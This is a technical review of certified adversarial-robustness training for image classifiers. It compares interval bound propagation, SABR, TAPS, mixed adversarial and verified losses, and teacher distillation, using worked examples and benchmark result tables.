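Interval bounds do worst when the limit is on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. With a limit of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training classified 70.2% of images correctly under attack, compared with 55.3% for training with Wong and Kolter's bound and 32.0% for IBP. The paradox doesn't hold here, because the tighter bound gave better certified training.

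De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that certified training loses accuracy because of ReLUs that may switch within the perturbation set, since the bounds are loosest at those ReLUs. In experiments on artificial data, both the number of such ReLUs and the gap between certified and adversarial training grew as the radius increased and as the classes moved closer together. They couldn't change the number of switching ReLUs while keeping everything else fixed, so the evidence is only correlational. The study also left out the newer methods that combine intervals with attacks, which have much higher natural accuracy than plain IBP.

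### Comparing networks trained in different ways

A low interval loss is good evidence that a single network is robust, because it proves that few inputs lack certificates. If one network has a lower interval loss than another, that shows only that its worst-case margin minus the looseness of the interval bound is better on average. If only one of the two was trained on interval bounds, we should expect the looseness to differ greatly, whichever network is more robust.

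An attack and a tighter verifier together can separate the worst-case margin from the looseness of the intervals. The attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case margin, and the verifier gives a lower bound. Suppose IBP gives a margin of −0.2 for an input, a tighter verifier proves 0.5, and an attack finds 0.9. The worst-case margin is then between 0.5 and 0.9, and the looseness is between 0.7 and 1.1. The input is robust, and the interval margin is negative entirely because of looseness. If the interval loss falls during training while the margins under attack stay the same, tighter intervals are the likely reason.

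De Palma and colleagues found that the interval loss fell as the training radius grew for networks trained against multi-step attacks. Smaller logits alone could explain this, without tighter intervals. But propagation tightness doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, and in Mao and colleagues' experiments the tightness of adversarially trained networks rose from 0.001 at radius 2/255 to 0.007 at 8/255. The networks are different, but this suggests that tighter intervals explain some of the fall in loss. Even at a tightness of 0.007, the intervals were still more than 100 times too wide.

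A complete verifier can determine whether each input is robust, so it is the best way to compare networks trained on different bounds. It usually doesn't give the worst-case margin, because branch and bound can stop once it has determined the margin's sign. Measuring exactly how loose a bound is requires continuing the search to the minimum margin, which takes longer. Mao and colleagues made their exact measurements only on a small three-layer network.

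## Losses that combine attacks with interval bounds

The loss at an attacked input underestimates the worst-case loss if the attack misses the worst input, and the loss from interval bounds is usually far too high. Suppose a network has two labels, and for one image an attack finds an input with a margin of 1, while interval bounds guarantee only that the margin is at least −3. The cross-entropy is 0.313 at the attacked input and 3.049 for the interval bound, so the worst-case loss is between these two values.

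The best recent methods for ReLU networks train on both the adversarial loss and the verified loss. The verified loss tightens the intervals, which the adversarial loss alone would not do, but training only on the verified loss would lower natural accuracy.

### A small box around an attacked input

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) introduced SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions). For each training image, SABR runs an eight-step PGD attack to find a high-loss input. It then draws a box of radius λ·ε around that input, where λ is between 0 and 1, and shifts the box just far enough to fit inside the perturbation set. It runs IBP only on this small box. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary IBP training, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training.

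In the toy network at (1, 1) with radius 0.1, cross-entropy is highest at (0.9, 1.1). With λ = 0.5, the small box has radius 0.05 and centre (0.95, 1.05). Interval bounds with the merged last layer then give margins of 0.95 over a, 0.6 over b and 2.2 over c. The loss is 0.716, compared with 0.731 for the full set and 0.702 for the true worst case. But 0.95 isn't a valid lower bound on the margin over a, because that margin falls to 0.9 at (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the small box.

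Because of the ReLUs, shrinking the box can reduce the looseness more than proportionally. If a ReLU's input is centred on −1, an interval of radius 1 contains no positive values, so the output is exactly 0. Doubling the radius to 2 gives an output anywhere from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius grows more than proportionally with the input radius when negative inputs are more common than positive ones, as they found in trained networks.

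The position of the box matters a great deal at small radii. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2/255, SABR with λ = 0.05 had a certified accuracy of 61.0%. This fell to 27.4% with the box centred on the original image and 28.3% with the box placed at random. A one-step attack gave 58.2%. Müller and colleagues kept λ fixed, so a centred box might do better at a larger λ, but the large drop suggests that most of SABR's benefit at this box size comes from the attack. Letting the box extend beyond the perturbation set gave 61.9%, too close to 61.0% to show a difference on 1,000 images.

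SABR networks are also much easier to verify than adversarially trained ones. Under interval bounds over the full perturbation set at 2/255, 65.5% of the ReLUs in an adversarially trained network could switch between active and inactive, compared with 3.67% for SABR and 1.18% for IBP.

### An attack inside the network

TAPS, which Mao, Müller and colleagues proposed in 2023, splits the network instead of shrinking the input set. It runs IBP through the first layers to get an interval for each hidden unit at the split. These intervals form a box, which an attack then searches for values that give the remaining layers a high loss. The box includes hidden values that no allowed input can produce, which raises the loss, but the attack may miss the worst values in the box, which lowers it.

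TAPS runs a separate attack for each rival label. The attack for rival j searches the hidden box for the point where the true label's margin over j is smallest, and TAPS puts the margins from all the attacks into the cross-entropy formula. A single attack would use the same hidden point for every rival, and could miss a rival that scores higher than the true label elsewhere in the box.

If we split the toy network after its ReLUs, the hidden box is [1.8, 2.2] for h1 and [0.3, 0.7] for h2. The three attacks minimise 0.5·h1, 2·h2 and h1 + h2, which gives 0.9, 0.6 and 2.1. These are the same margins as with the merged last layer, because the remaining layer is linear and the attacks can find its exact minimum. With several layers after the split, the attacks could fail to find the minimum.

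The first layers also have to learn from these attacks, so TAPS passes the gradient at each attacked hidden point back to the ends of the intervals. The STAPS variant starts from SABR's small box instead of the full perturbation set.

### Mixing margins or losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, tried simpler combinations. Let a_j be the margin over rival j at the attacked input and v_j the verified margin from IBP. Let A and V be the cross-entropies computed from these margins, and let α be a weight between 0 and 1. Then

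CC-IBP loss = log( 1 + Σ_j exp( −[(1 − α)·a_j + α·v_j] ) )

MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α)·A + α·V

Exp-IBP loss = A^(1−α) · V^α.

CC-IBP averages the margins, MTL-IBP averages the losses, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses. All three use one attack and one interval pass per image. For the image with margins of 1 and −3, a weight of α = 0.1 gives:

| Method | Calculation | Loss | Push on attacked margin | Push on verified margin |
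|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | log(1 + e^−0.6) | 0.437 | 0.319 | 0.035 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.9 × 0.313 + 0.1 × 3.049 | 0.587 | 0.242 | 0.095 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.313^0.9 × 3.049^0.1 | 0.393 | 0.304 | 0.012 |

At the same α, MTL-IBP pushes the verified margin up almost three times as hard as CC-IBP and nearly eight times as hard as Exp-IBP. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, De Palma and colleagues chose weights that offset this difference, with α at 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. They also prove that, with cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than either of the others.

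The methods differ more when the attack is far from succeeding. Suppose the attacked margin is 10 and the verified margin is −3. CC-IBP's weighted average of the two is 8.7, which gives a loss of about 0.0002, so the image barely affects training even though it has no certificate. Exp-IBP gives a similarly small loss. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.305, nearly all from the verified part, so training keeps tightening the bounds.

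Fan and Li had already combined the two losses in 2021, using a special optimiser to balance their gradients, and reached 33.43% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MTL-IBP reached 35.44% without one. Simple mixtures are also quick to train. De Palma and colleagues report training times on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 of about 5 hours for MTL-IBP and about 39 for STAPS, though on different hardware.

### Expressivity

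De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter α can take it all the way from the adversarial loss to the verified loss. It has to meet three conditions:

1. At α = 0 it equals the adversarial loss, and at α = 1 it equals the verified loss.
2. For every α in between, it lies between those two losses.
3. It changes continuously with α and never falls as α rises.

CC-IBP, MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and SABR meet these conditions, with λ in the role of α for SABR. The weighted sum that Gowal and colleagues used in 2018 doesn't, because it mixes the verified loss with the loss at the original input, so no choice of weight makes it equal the adversarial loss.

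They hypothesize that this range matters more than the formula, because the best compromise depends on the radius and the verifier. At a radius of 2/255, branch and bound can handle fairly loose intervals, and small weights worked best. At 8/255, branch and bound helps much less, and all three new losses did well with α = 0.5.

The table gives natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The SABR figures for CIFAR-10 come from Müller and colleagues, and the other two come from De Palma and colleagues' own tuning of SABR.

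| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.09 / 63.78 | 80.11 / 63.24 | 80.61 / 61.65 | 79.24 / 62.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.71 / 35.27 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 53.97 / 35.04 | 52.38 / 35.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 38.61 / 26.39 | 37.56 / 26.09 | 38.71 / 26.18 | 38.68 / 25.85 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 19.62 / 11.87 | 20.15 / 12.13 | 22.73 / 13.30 | 20.33 / 12.39 |

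The four methods perform similarly in most rows, which supports the idea that the exact formula matters little. Exp-IBP's lead on ImageNet may not be real. To save computation, De Palma and colleagues verified only ImageNet networks with weights of at least 0.05, which favours the method that needs the largest weights. They also chose their settings on the same images they used for testing.

SABR's scores on Tiny ImageNet depend heavily on tuning. Müller and colleagues reported 28.85% natural and 20.46% certified accuracy with λ = 0.4. De Palma and colleagues reduced λ to 0.01 and strengthened the penalty on large weights, which raised natural accuracy by 9.8 points and certified accuracy by 5.4. The four tuned methods differ by only about half a point in certified accuracy, so most of CC-IBP's lead over the published SABR score came from tuning.

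The training procedure also affects certified accuracy. Fan and Li had tried the MTL-IBP formula with α = 0.5 as a baseline, training the network in stages. At 8/255, IBP could certify only 26.22% of the CIFAR-10 test images for their network. De Palma and colleagues reached about 34.6% with the same formula and α. They attribute the difference to Fan and Li's staged procedure and to their own use of initial weights and penalties designed for interval training.

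These experiments show that several expressive losses work well, but not that a loss has to be expressive. IBP-R is a better test because it isn't expressive. It adds a penalty based on interval bounds to adversarial training. In repeated runs that De Palma published in 2026, IBP-R reached 25.95% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 26.37% to 26.46% for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. Its natural accuracy was about the same, and the differences are within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was more than two points behind at 2/255, and its published result at 8/255 is only 27.55%. Expressivity therefore seems to matter most at larger radii, where training must rely more on the verified loss.

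The definition also doesn't quite fit the CIFAR-10 networks trained for a radius of 2/255, because De Palma and colleagues computed the interval bounds at that radius but ran the attack at 4.2/255. The attacked input can therefore lie outside the perturbation set, where its loss could exceed the verified loss.

Using an attack improved CC-IBP's certified accuracy much more at 2/255 than at 8/255. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked input with the original image, certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 63.78% to 38.80%, even though they raised α to make the network easier to verify. At 8/255 it fell only from 35.27% to 33.21%, and natural accuracy rose by 4.2 points.

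### Certificates need a separate verifier

None of these mixed losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the two-label example, if the attack has found the worst input, the worst-case loss is 0.313 and all three mixed losses are above it. If the attack has missed an input with a margin of −1, the worst-case loss is 1.313 and all three are below it.

Training therefore no longer produces certificates as a by-product. All three mixed losses are below ln 2 (about 0.693). A verified cross-entropy that low would certify the example, but the only proven margin here is −3. The average MTL-IBP loss still gives an upper bound on the share of uncertified examples, as the weighted sum from 2018 did, but at α = 0.004 the loss must be below 0.0028 for that bound to be less than 100%.

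A verifier has to produce the certificates after training, and at small radii it has to be a strong one. For the CC-IBP network trained for 2/255, IBP certified none of the CIFAR-10 test images. Using the better of IBP and CROWN on each image certified 52.37%, and branch and bound with up to 1,800 seconds per image raised this to 63.78%. At 8/255, where the verified part had a weight of 0.5, IBP alone certified 34.02%, and branch and bound added only 1.25 points.

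### Is a closer approximation better?

Müller and colleagues argue that SABR works because its small box gives a better estimate of the worst-case loss. To check this, they trained two small networks on MNIST at radius 0.1, one with IBP and one with SABR at λ = 0.1. Each had two convolutional layers and one linear layer, so an exact solver could find the smallest margin for each of the first 100 test images. They compared these exact margins with three estimates:

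- IBP on the full perturbation set, which can only be too low
- PGD with 50 steps and three restarts for each rival, which can only be too high
- SABR's small box, placed with the same eight-step attack as in training, which can be either.

SABR's estimates were closer to the exact margins on average than those from IBP or PGD, even though its attack was much weaker than the separate PGD attack. IBP was especially loose on the network trained with SABR. But the small box often didn't contain the worst case, so SABR's estimates were often too high to be valid bounds. These results support the argument for small networks on an easy dataset. The experiment used λ = 0.1, whereas Müller and colleagues chose λ = 0.4 for their main MNIST network at this radius.

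Even if SABR's estimate is closer, that may not be why it trains better networks. De Palma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They trained on four-fifths of the training images, using five different weights for each method and radius, and validated on the rest. They could not compute the exact worst-case loss for networks of this size, so they approximated it by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin of 100 validation images.

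They then chose the weight in two ways. One minimised the sum of the ordinary loss and the branch-and-bound loss, and the other made the training loss as close as possible to the branch-and-bound loss. After retraining on all the training images, they measured natural and certified accuracy on the test set:

| Method and radius | Lowest sum of losses | Closest approximation |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, 2/255 | 79.95 / 63.70 | 81.93 / 61.12 |
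| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 79.26 / 63.33 | 79.86 / 62.43 |
| SABR, 2/255 | 79.69 / 63.33 | 81.48 / 60.01 |
| CC-IBP, 8/255 | 53.62 / 35.11 | 51.45 / 35.29 |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 57.15 / 33.84 | 57.15 / 33.84 |
| SABR, 8/255 | 57.23 / 33.47 | 51.95 / 35.01 |

At 2/255, the closest approximation gave lower certified accuracy for all three methods. The best training losses were on average above the branch-and-bound loss, which is itself an upper bound, so they must have been well above the true worst-case loss. At 8/255, the best training losses were below the branch-and-bound loss, so they could have been above or below the true worst-case loss.

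A training loss can be useful without being accurate. At 2/255, a loss that is too high seems to help by making the network easier to verify. The experiment used one run per setting and measured closeness on only 100 images, but the drops of 2.6 points for CC-IBP and 3.3 points for SABR are much larger than the usual variation between runs.

### Distillation from a robust teacher

Two papers from 2026 add knowledge distillation to these losses. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network as well as to predict the correct labels. Here the teacher is adversarially trained, and the aim is to pass its accuracy on to the student while interval bounds keep the student verifiable.

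De Palma's CC-Dist (February 2026) adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss that compares the student's features, the values that enter the last layer, with those of a teacher that has the same architecture. For each feature, it averages the student's value at the attacked input with each end of the student's interval, using the same weight α as CC-IBP. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the original image to the farther of the two averages.

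Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value under attack is 1.2, and the student's interval runs from 0.2 to 2.7. With α = 0.1 the averages are 1.10 and 1.35, so the penalty is 0.35², or about 0.12. A wide interval increases the penalty even when the attacked value is close to the teacher's.

The baseline was CC-IBP without a teacher, retrained with the same seven-layer architecture. The last two columns give averages over six runs, with natural accuracy first. The 2023 figures are included for comparison.

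| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP, published in 2023 | CC-IBP, retrained | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.09 / 63.78 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.71 / 35.27 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 38.61 / 26.39 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 19.62 / 11.87 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 |

Distillation raised natural accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points compared with the retrained baseline. The 95% confidence intervals overlap only for certified accuracy at 8/255. The gain in natural accuracy on ImageNet was 2.2 points over the retrained baseline, but would have been 9.0 points over the 2023 scores.

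On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, similar penalties raised natural accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points and certified accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points for SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R. Only MTL-IBP's certified gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs. At 8/255, SABR and MTL-IBP gained no certified accuracy.

The repeated runs make it likely that the new term caused most of the improvement. De Palma also used the same formula for the penalty's weight in all the main experiments, so the gains don't depend on tuning it separately for each dataset. But the gains come partly from the teacher, since teachers trained only on unperturbed images gave worse results. Training a robust teacher also takes computation that the baseline doesn't need.

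Tuning may also achieve part of the gain. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the SABR configuration from the Pareto search by Kaulen and colleagues uses no teacher and matches CC-Dist's certified accuracy, but its natural accuracy is 1.4 points lower. The comparison is rough because that search used the test set.

The students behaved differently from their teachers. At 2/255, the verifier certified the teacher on 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images and the student on 64.4%. Natural accuracy on the full test set was 88.23% for the teacher and 81.55% for the student. At 8/255 the gap in natural accuracy was 23 points, and De Palma suggests that distillation helps less there because the two networks are less alike.

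### Distilling probabilities instead of features

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from June 2026, uses the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. Its loss, AD-CERT, has the same form as MTL-IBP but replaces the adversarial part:

AD-CERT loss = (1 − α)·KL( teacher at the original input ‖ student at the attacked input ) + α·V.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. In the two-label example, the student gives the true label a probability of 0.731 under attack. If the teacher gives it 0.9 on the original image, the divergence is 0.088. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.384, compared with 0.587 for MTL-IBP.

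Ordinary adversarial training keeps pushing the true label's probability towards 1. AD-CERT's teacher term stops raising that probability once the student matches the teacher, and lowers it if the student is more confident than the teacher, so ambiguous images get less extreme targets. The interval part still uses the correct label and pushes the verified margins up.

The teacher term isn't a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT isn't expressive in De Palma and colleagues' sense. If the student gives the true label a probability of 0.99 even at the worst input, while the teacher gives it only 0.6, the worst-case loss is 0.01 but the divergence is 1.18. This is deliberate, and the paper calls the term a surrogate for the lower bound. Unlike CC-Dist, AD-CERT doesn't use interval bounds in the distillation term.

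The paper reports that, in a common set-up with the same architecture, distilling probabilities gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than distilling robust features. Both methods use a teacher, so this gap doesn't measure how much AD-CERT gains from having one. The gap is also several times larger than the 1.2 points that feature distillation added at most in De Palma's experiments, possibly because the common settings suited the feature-based loss less well than the ones De Palma had chosen for it. The paper also reports state-of-the-art certified accuracy for ReLU networks on several benchmarks, but such a lead reflects the teacher and the tuning as well as the loss.
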